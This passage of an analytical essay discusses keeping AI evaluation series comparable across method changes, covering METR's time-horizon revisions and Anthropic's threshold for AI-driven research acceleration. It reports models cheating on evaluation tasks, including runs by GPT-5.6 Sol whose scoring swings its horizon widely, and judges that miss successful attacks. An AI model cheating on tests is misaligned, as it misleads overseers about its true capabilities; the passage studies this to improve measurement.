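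When an AI laboratory compares an old and a new judge on stored transcripts, the offset between their scores may not apply to later transcripts. If the new judge detects a kind of attack that the old judge misses, the offset will grow as that attack becomes more common. The laboratory should therefore include recent transcripts and repeat the comparison at the next assessment.

A parallel run should also examine the records that one method can't process. Coding software rejected more than 450,000 of the 1996 death records, and coders had processed only 13,703 of them by hand when the first report appeared. The software routinely rejected rare causes and complications of surgery, so the rejected records were not typical of all deaths. Anderson and colleagues argued that omitting the rest was unlikely to bias most ratios seriously, and they withheld ratios for causes that their sample covered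 poorly. In AI testing, the transcripts that an automatic judge can't process may include the longest and most unusual attacks.

The final file was far more complete. Miniño and Anderson report in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability* that only 0.9 per cent of the file's 2,318,212 records had no code under the new revision. Some codes were missing because the agency had lost the original input files. The double coding also exposed mistakes in the new software, which had assigned some deaths from tuberculosis and viral hepatitis to the wrong categories.

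### How long to keep both methods

One of the monitoring principles of the Global Climate Observing System, an international programme, is that old and new observing systems should overlap for a suitable period. How long is suitable depends on which conditions can vary. For example, a summer of overlap can't show whether a new thermometer reads differently in frost. For AI tests, the number of months is a poor guide by itself, because ten relevant models might be released in that time, or none.

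Switching to a new method on a fixed date can leave a gap in the data, as happened with US crime statistics. In January 2021, the FBI stopped accepting the monthly totals that many police agencies had sent it for decades and required a detailed record of each incident. More than a third of agencies, including the New York and Los Angeles police departments, supplied no 2021 data in the new format. This made national estimates for that year much less certain, and the FBI accepted the old format again for 2022. Accepting the old format until enough agencies had switched would have prevented the gap.

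Andrew Ho (2022) distinguishes three levels of bridge study in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, written for the board that oversees NAEP, the American school assessment. The levels help match the overlap between the old and new methods to the size of the change.

| Level | What the assessors run | What they still have if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | A few old tasks within the new test | An uncertain trend based on those few tasks |
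| Silver | Both full tests at the second assessment | A trend on the old test up to that point, and a new starting point |
| Gold | Both full tests at two assessments | Two overlapping trends, one on each test |

The bronze level is the anchor method, which Ho considers suitable when assessors expect no substantial change in what they measure or how they measure it. A silver bridge suits a moderate revision. The 1988 study that helped explain the NAEP reading anomaly was close to this level, but it took place after the anomaly had appeared. NAEP used a gold bridge for its move from paper to digital tests.

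The second overlap in a gold bridge shows whether the instrument effect is changing, as it did for Alzheimer's disease. A laboratory that changes its scaffold, exercises and judge together should therefore run both the old and new methods at two successive assessments. It could instead stagger the changes, as Ho suggests for revisions that are not urgent. The laboratory could then estimate the effect of each change separately and use a cheaper bridge for smaller changes.

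The old and new methods can show different trends even if assessors run both indefinitely. NAEP has kept two series since its redesign in 1984, and Haertel notes that their trends do not quite match where they cover the same years. Running both versions can also help assessors update a series without ending it. When NAEP updated the procedures of its long-term series in 2003–04, it ran the old and new versions side by side, found that the results differed by only a few points, and continued the trend.

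### Comparing over a moving window

Ho argues that a scale should keep its meaning within any moving window of four to eight years, but need not stay strictly comparable with its first year. Assessors would replace some of the common tasks in every round, so that each test shares tasks with the ones before and after it. He compares this to the consumer price index, where statisticians replaced the rotary phone with a mobile phone, and nobody needs to know what a rotary phone would cost today.

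This approach keeps the tasks relevant, but one of Ho's reasons for accepting it doesn't apply to AI. He accepts shifts in the detailed meaning of a score because NAEP reports only on large groups and attaches no serious consequences to any pupil's result. AI assessors report on individual models, and a single result can decide whether a developer releases one. A moving window therefore suits a chart of industry progress better than a safety threshold set years ago. A laboratory that uses a moving window should review its threshold before the tests it was based on leave the window. It should also define the window in generations of models, since eight years would cover almost the whole history of large language models.

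### Checking both methods against what happens

A parallel run shows how far two methods differ, but assessors need outcomes to tell which one is right. SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that US bank supervisors issued in 2011, recommended "parallel outcomes analysis" when a bank adjusted a model. The bank would compare the original and adjusted models' forecasts with what happened. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more work before it could replace the original.

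The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced that guidance. The new section on outcomes analysis still recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, and gives back-testing as an example, but it does not mention testing an old and an adjusted model side by side. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI. Testing both models in parallel is still a sound idea, but banks can no longer cite it as current supervisory advice.

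AI evaluators have few real outcomes to check their methods against, since the worst harms have not happened. They can still compare both methods with incidents in real use, or with a few realistic, expensive tests. If the new method ranks models in the same order as those tests and the old one does not, the laboratory has a reason to switch. The size of the offset between the two methods can't provide that reason.

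### Parallel runs in AI testing

AI evaluators have already used parts of this design. Epoch added scores for selected models on the corrected FrontierMath, and when METR introduced a new suite of tasks, it made new estimates for models it had already tested. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on two scaffolds, which amounts to a parallel run with a single model.

In the Astra results, the gain from the second scaffold varies too much to treat as a constant offset. It averages 54 points across the six effort settings, with a standard deviation of about 17. If independent models varied as much, the laboratory would need more than 120 of them to estimate the average offset to within 3 points. Even that estimate would be of little use for converting scores, because the gain depends so strongly on the effort setting, so ARC Prize is right to keep the two sets of scores separate.

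### Cost, delay and the kinder number

Parallel runs can be expensive. ARC Prize spent about $43,000 on Astra's two runs at maximum effort, and at that price 28 models would cost $1.2 million. The cost can also stop a justified change. According to Polivka and Miller, experts recommended improvements to the unemployment survey in the 1970s, but these did not go ahead because there was no money for a large overlap sample.

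If the laboratory replaced only the judge, it can avoid most of the cost by regrading stored transcripts. Otherwise, it can start with a small pilot to learn whether the differences between the methods vary enough to justify a full study. If it can't run even a pilot, it should mark a break in the series instead of guessing the offset.

The objection about delay is weaker, because a release decision does not have to wait for the parallel run to finish. The laboratory can use both results for the model in question and leave the conversion until later. The new bank guidance similarly allows a bank to use a model in urgent cases before validation is complete, if the bank informs the relevant people of the model's limitations and considers extra controls, such as limits on its use.

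Running both methods also lets a developer choose which result to report. The developer could switch methods between releases and present a difference caused by the switch as a fall in risk.

Before the parallel run begins, the laboratory should name a series of record, the one series on which it will base its published trend and its decisions. The old method would normally supply this series until the run ends, and the laboratory would publish the new results beside it. The exception is when the old method has a known fault that hides danger, such as a scorer that misses successful attacks. The laboratory should also agree in advance to investigate any alarming result on the other series, so that it can't use the series of record as an excuse to ignore one.

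It also needs a stopping rule. For the hacking test, the rule might require:

- a margin of error of 3 points or less for the average offset, after allowing for related models;
- at least five models close to the safety threshold;
- results from two successive assessments, with no sign that the offset is changing;
- a final date, after which the laboratory either publishes a wider margin or marks a break.

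The rule for ending the parallel run should depend on how precisely the laboratory knows the offset, not on its value. Otherwise the laboratory could keep adding models until the conversion favoured its latest release. Once the run ends, the new method's results become the official series. The laboratory should still test a new model with the old method occasionally, because the offset may differ for models that did not exist during the parallel run.

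## METR's time horizon through its revisions

METR, a non-profit evaluation organisation in Berkeley, publishes the time horizon series, one of the most widely read in AI. In 2026 it changed the series' tasks, test software and statistical analysis. It also publishes the results of individual runs, so outsiders can work out how each change affected the estimates.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which an AI model's chance of success falls to half. The metric measures capability, but METR prioritises evaluations used to assess the risks of autonomous AI, according to its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

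METR first establishes how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response model with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The 80 per cent horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on the original tasks, the model had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80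 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. These values imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.6.

### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

In January 2026, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and added 73, bringing the total to 228. It also updated 53 tasks, changing the definition of 27, the human time of 13, and both for another 13. Most of the removed and updated tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that made cheating easy. The other 102 original tasks carried over unchanged and make up less than half of the new suite.

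The new suite has 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, up from 14, so it measures strong models more precisely. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of these long tasks and estimated the rest.

METR re-estimated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models that had a version 1.0 result. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Others were so far behind the best models at release that re-estimating them would hardly have affected the trend. METR had tested o1-preview and an early GPT-4 on the new tasks before those models were withdrawn, but with the old software. The release gives both the original and revised estimates for seven models.

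| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

From version 1.0 to version 1.1, the weak models' horizons fell and the strong models' horizons rose, which widened the gap between them. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on version 1.0 and 61-fold on version 1.1. Anyone who checked only the average offset would miss this and think the two versions were interchangeable, because the seven changes average out to a fall of about 4 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

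The doubling time shows the same effect.

| Models released | Version 1.0 (days) | Version 1.1 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 (with old values for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR describes the change since 2023 as 20 per cent faster progress. Strictly, the doubling time is 21 per cent shorter, which makes the growth rate 26 per cent higher. The models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It accepted a slight change in what it was estimating to get a better task suite.

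The new doubling time of 131 days falls within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. As METR points out, this is weak evidence that the versions agree. The interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but the two versions share many tasks, so their results should differ by less than the interval implies.

Most of the difference between METR's old estimate of one doubling every seven months and its recent figures comes from looking at a shorter, more recent period. Version 1.0 already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, and the new tasks account for the further drop to 89 days. Some readers took the revision as news about AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, called faster progress the most relevant news in the update and compared the old seven-month estimate with current growth of about tenfold a year, which is a doubling time of 110 days.

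Old values can also remain published after a revision. In August 2026, the list of common questions on METR's results page still gave GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, which is the version 1.0 value. The version 1.1 value in the January release is 3 hours 34 minutes.

### The same tasks on new software

METR also replaced Vivaria, test software it had built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effect of this change from the effect of changing the tasks, METR compared five models' results on the version 1.0 tasks under both systems.

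| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

METR then compared each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria than on Inspect, apparently because Vivaria's scaffold suited them. The other three models showed no significant difference. On the new tasks, however, METR ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 with both systems and found almost identical horizons. o3's was 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect.

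METR concludes that the software explains only a small share of the changes between versions. The comparison on the new tasks supports this, but five models are too few to establish it firmly. The changes in the table average a fall of about 6 per cent, but even if the models are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of a third to a rise of almost a third. The comparison also provides no correction for a model that METR ran on only one system. But the software can't explain the 35 per cent fall in the time horizon of the March 2023 GPT-4, because METR ran that model on Vivaria both times.

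Scaffolds can still vary between models after METR's move to Inspect. METR tries each new model on a small separate set of tasks and then chooses a suitable scaffold for it, so a difference between two models' results on version 1.1 may partly reflect their scaffolds.

### A trend joined from two versions

METR has no version 1.1 results for models from before 2023, so it can't compare growth on the two versions over the whole period. It combined the version 1.0 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the version 1.1 values for later models into a single trend. The combined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the version 1.0 trend. METR's chart marks the three older values in a different colour.

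A sizeable error in those values would have little effect on the long trend. If the new tasks would have halved all three, the series would have one more doubling than the 13 or so since 2019, which would shorten the doubling time by about two weeks.

The shape of the trend is less certain. The join falls between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, close to the models whose values fell most. Because GPT-4's value fell while GPT-3.5's stayed the same, the joined series has a smaller step between them and steeper growth afterwards. METR notes that a straight line fits the joined trend slightly less well than the old one. The join may explain part of this difference in fit, but finding out how much would require testing the early models on the new tasks.

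### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR explains that the procedure had included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to raise the 50 per cent horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed those of earlier models less.

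The mistake had widened the gap between the two ends of the series, so the doubling times in the January release are too short, though probably only slightly. A cut of 20 per cent is about a third of a doubling, and the trend from 2023 to 2025 covers about eight doublings. Cutting only the most recent values by 20 per cent would lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to about 136.

The research note also examines choices that could reasonably have been made differently. These choices matter most for the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction.

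| Alternative choice | Effect on the 50 per cent horizon of the strongest models |
|---|---|
| Fit another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Use only the private tasks | Down by 40% for Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| Cap human times at 8 hours | Down by 10–15% |
| Correct for noise in the human times | Down by perhaps 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

In one test, METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. The model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better.

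If every model's curve has its own slope, the measured time horizon can fall when a model has become more reliable. Suppose two models both solve 60 per cent of four-hour tasks, but one solves 95 per cent of 15-minute tasks and the other only 85 per cent. The more reliable model's curve is steeper, so it reaches 50 per cent at 6.2 hours, while the other model's curve reaches it at 9.3 hours.

Using the same slope for every model largely prevents this. In METR's tests, a common slope also gave the best predictions on unseen tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed the advantage on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. METR could use its stored results to recalculate the whole series with a common slope.

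A few tasks can greatly affect a model's time horizon. About 15 per cent of METR's suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did so well on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, its success rate was 100 per cent, compared with 0 for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6's high scores may well be genuine, but its horizon still depends heavily on METR's decision to include a handful of research problems.

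The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 per cent of its own estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they appear, since some rank at the top only because their recorded times are too long. This inflates the horizons of models that solve them. METR found little effect on models before Opus 4.5, so correcting for the noise would change the recent trend as well as the level.

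### Horizons above 16 hours

By spring 2026, the best models could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving METR with few tasks hard enough to measure the limits of their ability. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had a horizon about half as long as Opus 4.6's, which is inside that interval. Because both models took the same tasks, overlapping intervals don't mean the models are equally capable, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

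On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks takes longer than 30 hours.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that Mythos had exhausted the suite only at 50 per cent success, which he considers a low bar. The same tasks still leave plenty of room at 80 per cent. He is right that a stricter success rate would keep the horizon within the measured range for longer, and METR can calculate the horizon at that rate for every model in the series.

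However, the 80 per cent horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve. METR (2026) warns in a note on the metric's limits that a model's 80 per cent horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it rarely solves, because the improvement flattens the curve. In METR's study of modelling assumptions, alternative curves raised recent models' 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. Making the 80 per cent horizon the headline figure would put the estimate further below the length of the longest tasks, but it would still depend on the choice of curve.

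Cheating became a bigger problem in June 2026, when METR published results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which it had cheated. METR normally searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review them before deciding how to score them.

The two figures for Sol differ by a factor of 24, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule matters as much as about 18 months of progress. The higher figure is also nine times the length of the longest task, so METR could reach it only by extrapolating far beyond its data.

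Applying one scoring rule to every model would make the series more consistent, but it would not solve the problem if newer models cheat more often. When a model cheats, the run doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task honestly. To find out, METR would have to close the loophole and run the task again, as Anthropic did with the leaked answers on BrowseComp.

### Longer and more open-ended tasks

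METR extended its tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

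Some of the tasks require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Adding longer tasks of the same kind extends the existing scale, although a larger share of the human completion times may then be estimates. Adding tasks that require judgement changes what the series measures. If METR combined these with coding tasks in a single horizon, a model could get a lower value than before simply because the suite had become broader. Reporting separate horizons for the two kinds of task would show both progress in coding and weakness in judgement.

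Press accounts put the new doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), compared with about four months on the earlier plot. That difference is too small to count as acceleration. The move from version 1.0 to 1.1 had already changed the estimated doubling time since 2024 by 20 days, and 110 days is within version 1.1's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023.

### Why doubling times are steadier than horizons

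*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post of 29 November, examined how errors in the human times affect the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR's correction for noise lowers the horizons of the strongest models, so the two adjustments could partly cancel out.

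Suppose METR records a time of c × tᵃ for a task whose true length is t. Every horizon h then becomes c × hᵃ, and the doubling time is divided by a. The trend is steadier because c changes every horizon but does not affect the doubling time.

- If a is 1, every recorded time is wrong by the same factor, c. The horizons are wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time is correct.
- If a is 0.9, the recorded times fall further behind the true ones as tasks get longer. The doubling time then appears 11 per cent longer than it is.

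Such an error could arise if METR's fastest testers took on the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data. One person did the analysis, using code written almost entirely by AI, but the main result agrees with the algebra for errors that affect all tasks alike.

Progress can be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time humans take adds the same difficulty. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

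This affects comparisons between periods. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so its successors crossed much of the flat stretch before reaching an hour. If the doubling time were the same before and after the 30-minute mark, the later models would be improving faster at handling difficulty. The flat stretch may also help explain why GPT-4's values fell so far between versions, since a small change in success there can change the estimated horizon a lot.

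Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the published horizons. They recommend publishing the horizons with a chart of how human time relates to AI difficulty, particularly when a suite grows to include longer tasks. The chart would show whether a doubling means the same thing on the new tasks as on the old ones.

Forecasts are less certain than the past trend. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models to the version 1.1 data. The models fitted equally well and agreed about the past but made very different predictions, so a small change in a doubling time is a poor basis for choosing between forecasts.

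The choice of version can also affect conclusions about how AI agents fail. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls as it works through a task. If the rate stayed constant, succeeding twice at a task would be as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. The curve for two successes would then be exactly one doubling of human time from the curve for one. A smaller gap suggests that the failure rate rises on average.

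For five leading models in the version 1.0 data, Zhao found a gap of less than one doubling. In version 1.1, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Both results rest on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, including that longer tasks behave like extended versions of shorter ones. A simpler comparison, from work by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, changed very little between versions. The horizon at which a model succeeds in all four runs was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary horizon on version 1.0 and 2.39 times shorter on version 1.1.

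### Human testers and real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human times come from a small, biased sample of its staff's peers. METR does recruit testers mainly through its staff's professional networks, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). It also pays a bonus to the fastest tester on each task, which pushes the recorded times down. But the testers don't know the projects they are working on, so they take longer than someone who does.

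These biases make it risky to read a horizon literally as hours of ordinary work, but they distort the trend only if they vary with task length or change between versions. Witkin's objection is strongest for long tasks, because METR has timed people on so few of them. A growing series needs human completion times from comparable testers at every task length.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's scale with data on work inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the two scales base task length on different people's working speeds. Naam notes that a specialist could be up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled testers.

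Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If so, METR's series would increasingly overstate how much work AI models can do unaided in a real company. But the evidence covers only a few months and compares OpenAI's data with an extrapolation of METR's trend rather than with new METR measurements. A direct test would run the same successive models on both sets of tasks, with human completion times from people who know the work equally well.

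## Thresholds tied to a metric, and who may change it

Nobody has to act on the new values when METR revises its time horizons. But some developers have promised stronger security, an outside review or a delay once a model crosses a threshold on a metric. If such a developer changes the metric and keeps the same numerical threshold, it also changes when the promise applies.

### Translating a threshold

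Suppose the laboratory has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more on its hacking exercises. It then adopts a new method that produces scores 6 points lower on average, give or take 3. If the threshold stays at 50, the laboratory has weakened its promise, perhaps without noticing, because the safeguards now apply only to models that would score about 56 or more on the old method.

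To keep the promise the same, it has to lower the threshold to 50 − 6 = 44. The true offset could be as small as 3 or as large as 9, so the right value is probably between 41 and 47. A cautious laboratory would choose 41. If low scores are dangerous, as with the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, it would choose the upper end of the range instead.

A cautious threshold of 41 flags a model that scores 42 on the new method, even though that model would probably have scored about 48 on the old one and been allowed under the original promise. The laboratory can check by running the model on the old method, as it should for any model near the threshold.

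The laboratory should also avoid adding the margin again each time the method changes. Three changes, each with a margin of 3 points, would tighten the threshold by 9 points, but if the errors are independent, the combined margin is only 3 × √3, or about 5 points. It is better to carry the best estimate and its margin forward as separate numbers and apply the margin once.

A translation is needed only when the measure changes. Developers also change the threshold itself, or what they have to do after crossing it.

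| What changes | In the hacking example | At Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | A new scaffold or judge | Adding unreleased models to an estimate of the pace of progress |
| The threshold | 60 points instead of 50 | Rewording the threshold for automated research in April and July |
| The required response | A written risk analysis instead of a delay | Dropping a pledge to pause development in February |

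Statistical methods can correct for a new measure, but moving the threshold or weakening the response is a decision about how much risk to accept and needs a different kind of justification. A laboratory that changes its method but keeps the threshold at 50 has in effect moved the threshold, even though it has announced only a new measure.

Since Anthropic changed its policy in February, the same test result can lead to a different action. An earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model beyond a capability threshold only with the required safeguards in place. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would also have stopped training unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The rewritten policy replaced this trigger with more flexible responses.

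### How Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases:

1. Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of 5.
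2. The pace of AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The second case requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the baseline rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

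Doubling the rate means making two years of baseline progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, their product grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow about 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

The threshold therefore applies to a ratio:

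R = current rate of progress / baseline rate of progress

If a new instrument scores every model 6 points lower, R doesn't change, because both rates stay the same. But R does change if the new instrument stretches one part of the scale more than another, as METR's new task suite did when it raised strong models' time horizons and lowered those of weak ones.

The policy doesn't specify an index, a set of models or a statistical method for estimating R, but it does require the baseline to be the fastest earlier rate of progress. This makes the choice of baseline less arbitrary and the threshold harder to meet. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Without this rule, a developer whose rate of progress then doubled could claim a ratio of 3.8 against the earlier period instead of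 2 against the later one.

### The measures behind "not reached"

Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey about model use in its periodic risk report of February 2026. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also given METR unpublished results from its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

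Later estimates relied more on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The online analysis *Over eight months of progress in two* examined whether the index scores Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview marked the start of a faster trend. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in a card for a Haiku model.

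In its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" and concluded that its models had not reached the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

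METR saw the private version of that report and calculated from its figures that the acceleration was 1.97 times. That is below 2, but a reader of the public report could just as easily have assumed 1.3. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. They thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

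A developer can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the estimate and its margin of error, instead of only reporting which side of the threshold it falls on. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small for any of these methods to detect.

### METR's estimate of 1.9

METR's main report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on the same day. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. The Indian Express quotes the report's central finding that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

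METR also drew on other evidence and judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research. 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on the subject, puts METR's best guess at about 80 per cent.

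The interval includes 2, so we can't tell from the index whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If the interval is read loosely as a probability range, the true ratio has a 40 to 50 per cent chance of being above 2. Anthropic has crossed the threshold if uncertainty is treated cautiously, as with the translated threshold of 41, because the upper end of the interval then applies, but not if Anthropic has to be sure before it acts, because then the lower end applies. The policy only requires the cause of the acceleration to be plausible, but doesn't specify how sure Anthropic must be of the acceleration's size.

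### Which part of the dispute turns on the instrument

The answer also depends on what analysts count as progress and how they measure it.

| Measure | Apparent increase |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index, including the latest unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| Growth of Anthropic's index, before those models were added | About 1.7 times |
| Growth of Anthropic's index, allowing for a one-off jump | About 1.4 times |
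| Code shipped per engineer, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times |
| Productivity with the best internal model, as staff estimate it | About 12 times |

The last two figures measure different things from the first three. Anthropic reported the figure for code in June in *When AI builds itself*, and METR collected the productivity estimates from interviews and informal polls on Slack. Both are far above 2, but the policy distinguishes productivity from progress, so neither can be used directly. Engineers can produce eight times as much code without their models improving twice as fast, for example if they are waiting for computing power to run experiments.

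Adding unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. There is good reason to include these models because they are part of Anthropic's progress. But outsiders can't test them, and an earlier estimate based on fewer models isn't comparable with the new one. To show how much of the rise comes from adding models, Anthropic would have to publish the ratio with and without unreleased models at each assessment.

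The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the lowest figure, according to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic's Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rises by 19. If the larger run accounts for 5 of those points, the remaining 14 are 1.4 times the earlier yearly rise. Both analyses use the same scores and differ only in the shape of the fitted trend.

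METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version showed progress at about twice the old rate. The 1.9 figure is therefore less likely to depend on those choices. But Ord's objection is about how to interpret a jump, and one year of data includes few models for telling a jump from a steeper trend. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. If he is right, outsiders are arguing about the less important evidence.

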